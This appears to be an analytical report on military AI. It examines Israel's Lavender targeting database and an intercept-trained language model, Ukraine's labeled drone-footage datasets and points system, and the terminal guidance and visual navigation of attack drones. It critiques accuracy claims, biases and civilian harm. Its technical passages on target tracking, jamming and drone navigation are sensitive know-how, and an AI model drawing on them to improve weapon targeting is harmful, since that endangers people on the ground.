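In its full reply to The Guardian, the IDF, Israel's military, denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said the database was meant to produce up-to-date layers of information on the military operatives of terrorist organizations, and was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack.

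The IDF said that such tools only help analysts gather and study intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the person meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. The IDF also said that members of organized armed groups are lawful targets under that law, and that Israel's legal policy had not changed during the war.

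The IDF also rejected the officers' account of fixed limits on civilian deaths. It said that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. It added that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that its aircraft calculated release points for the rest to keep them accurate. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. It later told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that AI tools had if anything reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

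Part of the disagreement may arise because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. However, the officers also said that the military had authorized them to skip the independent examination, which directly contradicts the IDF's statement. The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, unless the military had stopped using that tool or does not consider a ranking by likelihood a prediction.

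Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how much the military used these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems. The 10% figure rests on officers' memories of an internal check, and the military has published no error rate.

### Whether strikes became training labels

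Suppose an army bombs a man whom a model marked as a suspected militant, records him as a dead militant and adds his data to the training set. If he was a civil defense worker, the next model learns to classify people with his habits as militants. It marks more of them, and the resulting strikes produce more false records. Nobody could find the error from these records alone, because they would list each person killed as a correctly identified militant.

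Abraham's sources described the conditions for such a loop. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the military dropped this check for people AI had marked as junior militants. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, but the officers did not know who had been inside.

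Ground units also recorded civilians as militants. In August 2025, +972 Magazine cited the case of a battalion in Rafah that had killed about 100 Palestinians and listed them all as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. In late 2024, the military's Southern Command estimated, without a list of names, that about 17,000 militants were dead.

But these totals could hardly have trained a model like Lavender, because a count without names can't be used to label anyone's phone records. The database of 47,653 people was compiled more carefully. Sources said its names came from the armed groups' own documents, and that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death the military considered certain. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 certain and 1,570 probable deaths. The military did not dispute these numbers in its first response, but three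 weeks later it called them incorrect.

The 83% in the magazine's headline comes from comparing these roughly 8,900 deaths with a total death toll of 53,000. It includes people killed beside a target and in every other kind of attack, so it is not an error rate for a targeting model. The database also omits militants whom the military could not identify by name.

Published accounts describe the false records and the missing checks in some detail, but none describes strike results, from either the database or the field reports, being fed back into Lavender or any other model as training labels.

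### A language model trained on intercepts

General-purpose language models have probably been trained on few military records. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025 as part of a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was training its own large language model on millions of intercepted conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed. One said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, only part of which came from surveillance.

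The unit wanted its own model because existing ones handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, according to a 2024 lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's leader. Transcripts of everyday speech are scarce on the internet, so even calls by people who were not suspects were useful for training. A call in which someone says he is waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but a security source called such calls "gold" for this purpose.

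A model trained to predict the next word of these conversations learns the dialect but not who belongs to an armed group, because the transcripts don't label membership. The danger comes when officers ask the model about particular people, which sources named as a main purpose. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, said that an officer could ask whether two people had ever met. He also conceded that such models often give nonsensical answers. A plausible false answer would be worse, because the officer would have less reason to look for the original call.

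The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the military had deployed it. The military did not answer specific questions but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the greatest possible accuracy.

The military was already using smaller language models, mainly in the West Bank, to translate and sort intercepts. Two sources said the models also helped it find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Anger is weak evidence that someone plans an attack. If 10,000 people speak angrily in a month and 50 of them plan violence, a model that detects anger perfectly will flag all 10,000, and 99.5% of them will have no such plan.

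As with Lavender, demand could determine how many people the military acted against. One source said a division commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. Several sources worried more about the number of arrests than about the models' accuracy, because a vague suspicion can be enough to hold a Palestinian for six months without charge, and the military can extend the term.

### Human bias and model bias

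The best argument for using a model comes from B., one of the officers who criticized the bombing, who trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago." People have always selected targets partly on prejudice, fear and anger, and they can't reliably report what influenced them. A model's bias is in principle easier to audit, because developers can run the model again on the same person with one feature changed, or compare its error rates for different groups.

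In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bruun and Bo (2025) accept that such bias is an old problem but argue that AI makes it worse by increasing speed and scale and by hiding the reasons for a recommendation. In one of their examples, a developer treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them heavily. The longer study behind the article, SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. It identifies ways models can fail but does not measure how often they do.

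SIPRI's study also describes the opposite failure, in which software overlooks civilians. An army that uses phone activity to estimate how many people are in an area will undercount those without phones. More representative data would help, but Bruun and Bo note that collecting it can mean more surveillance of the same population.

The law leaves some room for disagreement about proxies. Some experts told SIPRI that targeting profiles must rest on individual assessments, while others said that armies have broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that an unreasonable criterion would exceed that discretion if it caused foreseeable, systematic errors. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and negligence can be enough for a violation. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), which presents an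 analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

B.'s argument overlooks how much human judgment went into Lavender. People defined "operative," chose the known members used to train the system, and lowered the threshold when their superiors demanded more targets. The calculation may have been cold, but these people were working under the same pressure and grief as the soldiers B. distrusted.

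As with Project Maven, a lower error rate can still mean more mistakes if the number of targets grows. The errors of several analysts may partly cancel out if they have different prejudices and check each other's work, but a single model makes the same mistake about everyone with the same habits.

A recorded score can also make a decision look better founded than it was. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. An audit would require analysts who cannot see the scores to investigate a random sample of the people marked at each threshold, using a strict definition of membership, and to do the same for people selected by human analysts. Neither the Israeli military nor anyone else has published such a comparison, so Lavender's reported 10% error rate cannot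 be compared with that of human analysts.

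## Ukraine since 2022: collecting and labeling combat footage

Anyone can usually recognize a tank in a clear frame of drone video, so Ukraine's annotators have an easier task than the Israeli officers who labeled people by affiliation, which cameras don't record. The annotators' main difficulties have been the volume of video, the speed at which the front changes and, increasingly, the number of people in the footage.

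Ukraine's best-known labeled collection belongs to Avengers, a team that began as volunteers in 2022 and now works within the Ministry of Defence. The ministry calls the collection the world's largest manually labeled dataset of enemy military hardware, in a text it wrote for Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*.

### From roadside cameras to drone video

In the first weeks of the invasion, Russian columns drove deep into Ukraine, and the army needed to know what was moving where. The volunteers' first models recognized vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. CSIS reports that the footage's metadata gave the location, so a detection also showed where a column was.

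A fixed camera is a convenient place to start because its footage varies little. It always shows the same stretch of road, and vehicles pass at about the same distance. This limited variation left the models poorly prepared for the drone video that the team had to use once Russian forces left the north.

No commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone video at the time. The team wanted models that would help analysts label the footage, but people first had to label a large set by hand to train them. The ministry had too few staff, so volunteers and private companies did much of this labeling.

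The common rules for labels and metadata let the team combine everyone's work into what it calls a "universal military data set" and then filter it. A drone manufacturer can request footage that matches the altitude, camera and resolution of its product. The rules are not public, so outsiders can't see how labelers are supposed to classify a burned-out hull or a person without a visible weapon.

By 2025 a dedicated team of specialists was continuously annotating new video, and thousands of videos were arriving every day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus," told Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that good labels matter far more than a good model. In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, stresses that quantity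 matters too, and says his company trained its system on "millions" of videos.

The team compares models on its validation set of camouflaged and netted vehicles, which CSIS says does not overlap with the training data. That could mean only that no frame appears in both sets. This would be a weak safeguard, because frames a second apart are nearly identical and drones may film the same wreck for weeks. The radar collection ATRNet-STAR had a similar problem. Holding back whole flights and locations for validation is safer, but CSIS does not describe how the team divides its footage.

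A validation set full of hidden tanks can measure how many tanks a model misses. To measure how often the model raises false alarms, the set must also include tractors, wrecks and empty tree lines, in roughly the proportions that drones encounter. CSIS states that the validation set allows accurate assessment of false positives, so the ministry probably has false-alarm figures, though it has not published them.

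### DELTA, VEZHA and OCHI

Most of the labeled frames now come from DELTA, the military's shared digital map. According to Bondar's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (2024), a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started DELTA in 2016 and transferred it to the ministry in 2023. It combines material from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts and allies with reports that informants in occupied territory send through government apps and chatbots. In 2024 its developers began adding models that search video and text for enemy forces.

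VEZHA is DELTA's live video service. Several operators can watch one stream and together log what they see, such as a tank's position, a destroyed vehicle or an artillery strike. VEZHA links each entry to the map and adds a screenshot. These entries are close to labels, because a person has named an object at a particular time and place. CSIS does not say whether the team trains on them. If it does, any object that operators leave out would enter the training set as background. An operator in the middle of a battle records what the commander needs and may leave out a second truck or a civilian car on the same road.

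VEZHA's team also runs detection software on recorded video, but this takes so much computing power that the team reserves it for the hardest cases, such as low-resolution or high-altitude footage. People can see objects more easily in video from low-flying Mavic quadcopters.

OCHI is a separate, nonprofit system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder called the archive food for AI. Hunder (2024) reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that by December 2024 OCHI had stored 2 million hours of video since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Two million hours over roughly 1,000 days is 2,000 hours a day, or eight minutes per crew. Crews joined over time and do not all fly every day, but an average this low suggests that the archive holds only part of what the drones filmed.

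In June 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gave figures of more than 2 million hours and more than five terabytes a day for a government portal that had opened in March. These are almost the same as OCHI's earlier figures, but at its earlier pace OCHI alone would have reached about 3 million hours by June. The portal's figures may therefore be OCHI's old ones, so adding the two archives together would be unreliable.

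Each archive is far larger than the labeled collection. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's 2 million hours contain about 216 billion frames, while 5 million frames would fill only 46 hours of continuous video. Annotators presumably pick frames from many flights, so the labeled frames show much more variety than any 46 hours of flying would. But nearly all of the recorded video is unlabeled.

### Many small models instead of one

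Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that Ukrainian developers first imagined one huge platform that would "cover everything and do everything." They gradually turned to small models. Each model handles one kind of data, such as satellite images or footage from one type of drone, and developers often tailor it to one sector of the front. CSIS reports that small models can be much more accurate on drone footage than a single comprehensive one, but gives no scores.

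Some simple geometry helps to explain why. A camera that points straight down from height *h* with a field of view *θ* covers a strip of ground with the width

width = 2*h* × tan(*θ*/2).

A drone camera with a 60° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers about 115 meters of ground from a height of 100 meters, or 6 centimeters per pixel. A 7-meter tank then spans about 116 pixels, enough to show the gun barrel and hatches. From 1,000 meters, it spans 12 pixels and is little more than a blurry shape and its shadow. Operators can zoom in, so real footage doesn't follow these figures exactly, but a model for all drones would still have to learn to recognize tanks at both levels of detail, in both ordinary and thermal footage. A small model can devote all its capacity to one level of detail and one type of camera.

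Shaya's radar experiments support this approach when data is scarce, because a small set of images was most useful when all of them came from near the angle of use.

Small models also run on the cheap chips that fit in a drone, and developers can retrain one without changing the others, which helps because conditions vary along the front. In early 2025, Bondar described the Bakhmut sector as static, with both armies dug in, while elsewhere Russia was sending small squads across open ground. A model for Bakhmut mostly has to detect hidden objects, while one for the other areas has to detect moving people.

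Small, specialized models may not always be the better choice. If the comprehensive model also had to run with little computing power, it was probably too small to learn everything its developers wanted it to. A much larger model, trained on more data and running on a server, might beat the specialized ones, but nobody has published that comparison.

Specialization also leaves each model with less data. Splitting 5 million frames evenly by four altitudes, three cameras, three sectors and four seasons would produce 144 sets of about 35,000 frames. If one frame in 1,000 shows a particular air defense vehicle, each model would have only about 35 examples of it. Developers do not have to split the data that finely, and most start from free, publicly available models that already recognize shapes and edges, so they need fewer examples. Even so, a narrow model is likely to be weakest at recognizing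 rare vehicles.

A narrow model can also become useless as quickly as the roadside models did. If a drone has to climb to avoid gunfire, or its unit moves to another sector, the conditions no longer match the training data, and someone has to notice and load a different model. Each model needs its own tests and updates, which may be why Project Maven sharply cut the number of its algorithms for Ukraine.

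### Points for confirmed strikes

Since 2024, Ukrainian units have had another reason to record their attacks, because confirmed strikes earn them points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. Units upload their videos to DELTA, where specialists at Brave1, the state-backed technology platform, verify the results. Each claim is supposed to have at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). About 95% of Ukraine's drone units were taking part in April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

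The point values have changed a great deal. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* gives 40 points for a destroyed tank and 20 for a damaged one, and reports that killing a soldier had gone from two points to six. In August 2025 the commander of a drone team told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank earned eight points and a drone pilot 25. An infantryman was later worth 12, and the values are now secret. If these reports are comparable, a tank went from being worth 20 times as much as a soldier to two thirds as much.

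Mykhailo Fedorov, who introduced the points system and is now defense minister, told the BBC that motivation visibly changes when the point values do. In 2026 he said that raising the value of enemy soldiers had "paid off," according to The Kyiv Independent. But Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said the values changed because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry instead. Crews would probably have attacked more soldiers and fewer tanks even without the new values, so it is hard to tell how much the points contributed.

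The resulting record for 2025 contains about eight times as many hits on personnel as on heavy vehicles. According to Interfax-Ukraine, almost 240,000 of that year's 819,737 video-confirmed hits were on personnel and 29,000 were on heavy vehicles.

Officials say developers train AI models on this verified footage, Euromaidan Press reported in April 2026. They did not say which models, or how much of the training data comes from this footage. The points therefore affect the models in at least one confirmed way, but the size and direction of the effect can only be inferred.

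This probably affects the mix of training examples. If annotators drew frames in proportion to confirmed hits, the training set would contain eight soldiers for every heavy vehicle, and each change in the values could alter that ratio. Developers can compensate by giving rare classes more weight in training, but this does not add new views of a tank.

The second video is probably useful for training because it shows the same target from another height and angle. It also shows the aftermath, so the footage of confirmed strikes probably includes many wrecks and bodies. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. If that is common, the same wreck may appear under several confirmed strikes, and a model could learn to recognize wrecks as targets.

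Strikes that miss or hit the wrong thing earn nothing. In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), the US military lawyers Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski point out that published reports do not show whether units must submit all their footage, so a unit could withhold footage of a questionable attack. They still expect the system to encourage lawful conduct overall, because investigators can review the permanent record it creates. That may be true of the strikes in the record, but a developer who trains only on verified strikes will have few examples of a crew mistaking a farm truck for a military one, which are the examples a model most needs to avoid the same mistake.

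Verifiers also have to keep up with a growing number of drone hits. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. The October figure is about 8,300 a day. If each hit took five minutes to check, the work would require about 86 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Neither the number of people who do this work nor the share of claims they reject is public. A confirmed hit means that the drone struck its target, but not necessarily that it destroyed it.

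All of these effects are weaker if strike videos are only a small part of the Avengers dataset. DELTA also receives reconnaissance video, which crews record whether or not anyone attacks. The ministry has not published how many of its 5 million frames come from strike videos and how many from reconnaissance.

### The 70% figure

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has described the performance of Avengers in several ways over two years. The first figure in the table comes from its *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, and the 2025 detection figures come from its *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*.

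| Date | Video | Stated result |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | Drones and fixed cameras | 12,000 enemy vehicles and other equipment detected a week |
| 2025 | Over 50,000 streams a month | 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment, with one item detected in 2.2 seconds |
| August 2026 | Over 100,000 streams a month | 70% of all enemy targets, day and night |

The percentage stayed the same while the claim became much broader. "All enemy targets" presumably includes infantry, which the ministry lists among the contents of its dataset. A soldier seen from above is about half a meter across, so in the example of the camera pointing straight down, he takes up eight pixels from 100 meters and less than one from 1,000 meters. Adding soldiers should therefore have lowered the score unless the models improved by just enough to compensate. The ministry seems more likely to have repeated an older result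 in looser words, although it has not said so.

The ministry also does not define a detection. If a model finds a vehicle in only 5% of frames, and each frame is an independent chance, the probability of finding it at least once in 24 frames is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

Twenty-four frames take less than a second. Neighboring frames are so similar that the real probability would be lower, but a vehicle often stays in view for minutes. A model could therefore detect 70% of vehicles while missing each one in most frames, which might be good enough to alert an analyst but not to steer a drone. A detection rate of 70% per frame would be much more impressive.

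Calculating a percentage of "all enemy targets" requires knowing the total. In a labeled validation set, annotators have counted the targets, but the score depends on how many difficult images the team included. On live video, the obvious method is to compare the software's detections with those of human analysts, which tends to overstate the software's performance.

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in view, 800 in the open and 200 well hidden. Analysts find 90% of the open ones and 10% of the hidden ones, or 740 in all. The model finds 72% of the open ones and 5% of the hidden ones, or 586 in all, a true recall of 59%. If the analysts and the model work independently within each group, the model finds about 519 of the analysts' 740, or 70%. Testing the model against the analysts' labels therefore overstates its recall by 11 points, because people and software tend to miss the same vehicles.

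The false-alarm rate is the most important missing number. The length of the streams is also unpublished, but if each lasted an hour and the software raised one false alarm an hour, 100,000 streams a month would produce 100,000 false alarms, even though the software would be wrong about only one frame in 108,000 at 30 frames per second. The rate can't be worked out from the older count of 12,000 detections a week, because the ministry did not say whether people had confirmed the detections or whether it counted a truck three times if three drones filmed it.

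Yurii Myronenko, inspector general of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, said that the software detects a target and recommends engagement but that the operator decides, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. A false alarm then first takes up some of the operator's attention. But the ministry also lists a use in which an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic." The ministry does not say whether that logic includes a human decision. If it doesn't, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the 70%.

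### Civilians, prisoners and friendly tanks

The ministry's published list of what its frames show includes tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and aerial targets, but not civilians. The frames may well contain civilians, but nothing public shows whether or how they are labeled. The only other evidence concerns ZIR, the separate targeting module, which was trained on open-source data and recognizes civilian cars and minivans. CSIS's description does not show whether the software treats a civilian car as something to attack or something to spare.

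Most civilians have left the places that drones watch most closely, so the footage probably shows many more soldiers than civilians. If 98% of the people in it were soldiers, a model that labeled every person "infantry" would score 98% on a test using that footage. The test would not reveal that the model would mislabel 95% of the people in a town where only 5% were soldiers.

Surrendering soldiers may appear in the footage more often than one might expect, because crews have good reason to film them. One of the analysts who verify strikes told the BBC that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, since Ukraine can exchange prisoners. It is unknown whether annotators label these soldiers separately. The law of war protects people who have surrendered or are incapacitated by wounds, so "infantry" is too broad a label for deciding whom a drone may attack.

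Even a careful annotator might struggle to apply a narrower label than "infantry." The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026 in which a Russian soldier notices the attacking drone, throws his hands above his head and begins to run before the picture cuts out. The reporters saw panic, but a single frame could look like surrender. If the annotator marks it "infantry," the model learns that a person with raised hands is an ordinary example of a target.

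The points system also puts killed and gravely wounded soldiers in one category. That may be sensible for counting Russia's losses, but a model trained on it can't learn to tell a dead soldier from one who needs a medic.

Identifying a tank's type does not show which side it belongs to, because both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72 and each has captured vehicles from the other. If nearly all the T-72s in a dataset of enemy hardware are Russian, training does little to teach the model to distinguish them from Ukrainian ones. The model might learn to use painted markings if annotators also labeled enough Ukrainian tanks. An operator can check a detection against DELTA's map, which shows both friendly and enemy positions, but a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive updates on where Ukrainian tanks have moved since takeoff.

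The footage covers snow, mud and summer leaves, which is more variety than Maven's early models had, but the seasons may not be evenly represented. The Washington Post reports that Russian losses tend to spike in fall and winter, when there is less natural cover, so footage of confirmed strikes on soldiers probably shows bare trees more often than trees in leaf. A model trained on that footage would have the fewest examples of soldiers in summer, when they are hardest to see.

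Footage from the Ukrainian front doesn't include desert or jungle. If a foreign army trains models on it and then fights somewhere that looks very different, their performance could drop, as it did for Maven's models in the Philippines. The army would need labeled footage from that place to test for this beforehand.

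## Drone guidance and navigation since 2023

Since 2023, Russia and Ukraine have both used software to steer attack drones, mainly to guide them in the final approach to a target that a person has chosen and to navigate visually when satellite positioning fails. A few newer drones also search for targets themselves. An analyst can replay recorded video to check a doubtful detection, but this software has only a few seconds and often no radio link to anyone who could correct it.

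### Why jamming created the demand

A remotely piloted drone needs one radio signal to send video to its operator and another to receive commands. A jammer drowns out both with stronger noise on the same frequencies, and it can drown out satellite positioning signals the same way. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 meters, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine seconds to cross the last 250 meters, and if its video is jammed, the operator sees nothing during that time. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones, and a hill or building can block the signal as a drone descends.

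Even a working link can be too slow. Operators reported delays of two to three seconds to CSIS, during which a truck moving at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 meters.

Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable do not use radio. Both armies turned to them in 2024 and early 2025 while machine vision was still unreliable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But a cable limits where a drone can fly, so demand for onboard software remained.

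### Terminal guidance

The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then flies the drone the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its system to CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm tracked the truck and another controlled the flight, while a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

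The software has to recognize the same object from one frame to the next while the object's appearance changes. A truck that spans 20 pixels at 500 meters spans 200 at 50 meters, with details that were not visible in the first frame. The software doesn't need to classify the object as a truck, because the pilot has already made that judgment.

The most direct training data for a vehicle tracker is video in which annotators have given each vehicle its own identity and kept it the same in every frame. This takes much more work than drawing boxes on single frames. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, therefore trained a tracker on single labeled frames. The team, which included researchers from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, tested it on 119 publicly available drone videos, most showing several vehicles.

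The best version of the tracker mistakenly changed a vehicle's identity 471 times in about an hour of video. With three vehicles in view on average, that is one change per vehicle every 25 seconds. A version trained only on general photographs made 490 such errors. Further training on automatically labeled military drone footage raised the number to 572, because the labeling software often outlined patches of ground and missed small vehicles.

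These were reconnaissance videos, processed at about five frames a second. Terminal guidance follows a single object and would normally use a higher frame rate, so the study does not show how often an attack drone loses its target. It does explain one cause of confusion, which is that many trackers rely on the assumption that an object moves only a little between frames, and this fails when the object disappears for a while.

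If smoke hides a truck moving at 50 km/h for two seconds and the software can't predict its path, the truck could be anywhere within 28 meters of where it was last seen. After four seconds, the radius doubles and the search area quadruples. A similar truck parked there may match the software's stored image better than the real target, which is still half hidden. The drone will then follow the wrong truck, even though the pilot chose correctly.

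In combat footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armored vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, the Institute for the Study of War reports. The software may have transferred its lock to the debris, but the video alone can't rule out a mechanical fault.

Accounts of how far away the software can recognize a target also differ. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometer in combat, up from 300 meters, and 2 kilometers in the best conditions. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 meters. Both may be right, because the cameras differ. With a 60° field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a 7-meter tank at 500 meters spans only about eight pixels. A higher-resolution camera or a narrower view would capture the tank in more pixels.

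### Visual navigation

A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its movement by tracking features of the ground from one image to the next, a method called visual odometry. It usually combines this estimate with readings from motion sensors. Much of the calculation is ordinary geometry, but a neural network can learn to pick out reliable features, or can train on video and position logs to estimate movement directly.

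Camera-based navigation requires enough visible detail on the ground. A system from the American company Skydio originally worked only below 30 meters, because the camera could not see enough distinct features from higher up. CSIS reports that better geometric methods and a large amount of the company's own data raised the limit to 300 meters.

Motion sensors alone soon become unreliable. If a sensor reports an acceleration that is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the position error after time *t* is

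error = ½*bt*².

With *b* at 0.01 meters per second squared, the error is 18 meters after one minute but 1.8 kilometers after ten. A camera slows this growth because it shows how the drone is moving over the ground. But a single camera measures only angles, and software needs the drone's height to convert them into distances. If the software overestimates the height by 5%, it will also overestimate the distance flown by about 5%.

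CSIS gives no drift rate for any of the drones it describes. The table below uses an assumed error of 10 meters per kilometer flown (1%) and shows how much the total drift depends on whether the errors point in the same direction.

| Distance flown | Final error if all errors point the same way | Typical final error if their directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 100 m | about 30 m |
| 200 km | 2 km | about 140 m |
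| 1,250 km | 12.5 km | about 350 m |

A slightly misaligned camera would cause errors in a consistent direction, while blurred images would cause more random ones. Real flights have some of both. The Ukrainian company ZIR, which makes the targeting module of the same name, tested its navigation on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point. This test doesn't reveal much, because a 1% error over that distance would be less than 50 meters, and errors on the way out can cancel errors on the way back.

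On longer flights, the software has to correct its estimate of the drone's position by comparing the camera image with stored satellite images or terrain data. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Brian Streem of the drone company Vermeer describes a neural network that does this. Such a network must learn which parts of a landscape stay recognizable when the light, season and viewing angle change. It can learn this from pairs of images of the same place taken at different times.

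If most of the pairs come from summer, the network may rely on the colors and edges of fields. Snow hides these, a problem Euromaidan Press also mentions. Harvest should have a similar effect, because it can change a field's color and texture in a day. Shelling flattens buildings and tree lines and leaves craters that are missing from the stored image. This damage is worst near the front, where jamming also makes visual navigation most necessary. None of the published accounts measures how much accuracy drones lose from these changes.

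A false match can be worse than no match, because the software may confuse two similar road junctions and replace a small position error with one of several kilometers. Developers can guard against this by having the software reject any match that implies an impossible jump from the last estimate. This check weakens as drift accumulates, because the software must then accept larger corrections.

Ukraine's long-range drones use map matching along routes that can have more than 1,000 waypoints. In early 2025, operators still mostly steered the Lyutyi, one of the most successful types, by hand on its final approach.

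### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

The best-known claim about these systems is that they raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS published it in early 2025, on the evidence that several people from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed the figures were correct. It doesn't give the number of flights, the units involved or the dates. CSIS attributes the improvement to "autonomous navigation," a term it uses to include terminal guidance.

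The size of the improvement depends on which pilots are used for comparison. CSIS also reports that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the highly skilled pilots, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. The software might still be very valuable to an army short of skilled pilots, since CSIS says people can learn to use it in a day or less.

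Nobody appears to have compared the same crews flying similar missions with and without the software. Units with the new modules may have had better pilots or easier targets. Some drones also received digital cameras along with the software, and a better picture helps a pilot find targets.

The two rates may also have different denominators. Suppose crews launch 100 drones with terminal guidance, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 hit. The success rate is 75% of locks but 45% of launches. If ordinary drones hit on 15 of 100 launches, the software has tripled the success rate, but comparing 75% with 15% would suggest a fivefold increase. CSIS does not say whether its interviewees counted launches or locks.

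"Success" is also loosely defined. According to the study, crews expect to hit within a "reasonable radius," so the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where it would do serious damage.

CSIS also reports that the new drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, the average number needed is 1/*p*, which gives 1.25 to 1.4 drones at 70–80% and eight or nine at about 12%. The attempt counts are consistent with the success rates, but interviewees may have derived one from the other, so the two can't be counted as independent evidence.

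In a fair trial, every drone would have the module, with terminal guidance switched on or off at random for each mission. Someone outside the company would count every launch, including those where the drone never got near a target. An army could do this during a war without withholding drones from anyone, though crews would have to fly about half their missions without software they believe in.

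### From 10,000 drones to widespread use

Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, or about 0.5%. Breaking Defense reported that the true number of AI-guided drones might be much higher. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. That would have been about a million, but no published count shows whether it got them.

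In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. The manufacturer who complained about the cameras had tested machine vision for almost two years and called the technology "raw." He said terminal guidance worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and then to follow it if it moved. Another Ukrainian executive pointed out that Russia often jammed drones along the front line soon after launch, which is too early for software that guides only the last kilometer to help.

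These complaints are hard to reconcile with a success rate of 70–80% a few months earlier, unless that rate applied only to drones that had already locked on to a target, or only to a few good systems.

Use has grown since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), published in July in the newsletter Trench Art, described attacks on Russian supply lines by the American-made Hornet and other drones. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reported in early September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. Ukraine thus used as many Hornets in one summer as the total number of AI-guided drones it had ordered in 2024.

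Hornets are still a small share of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine allocated about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Launching Hornets at the summer's pace for a full year would use 40,000, or 0.4% of the 9 million. Other types also have guidance software, but nobody seems to have published a total for them.

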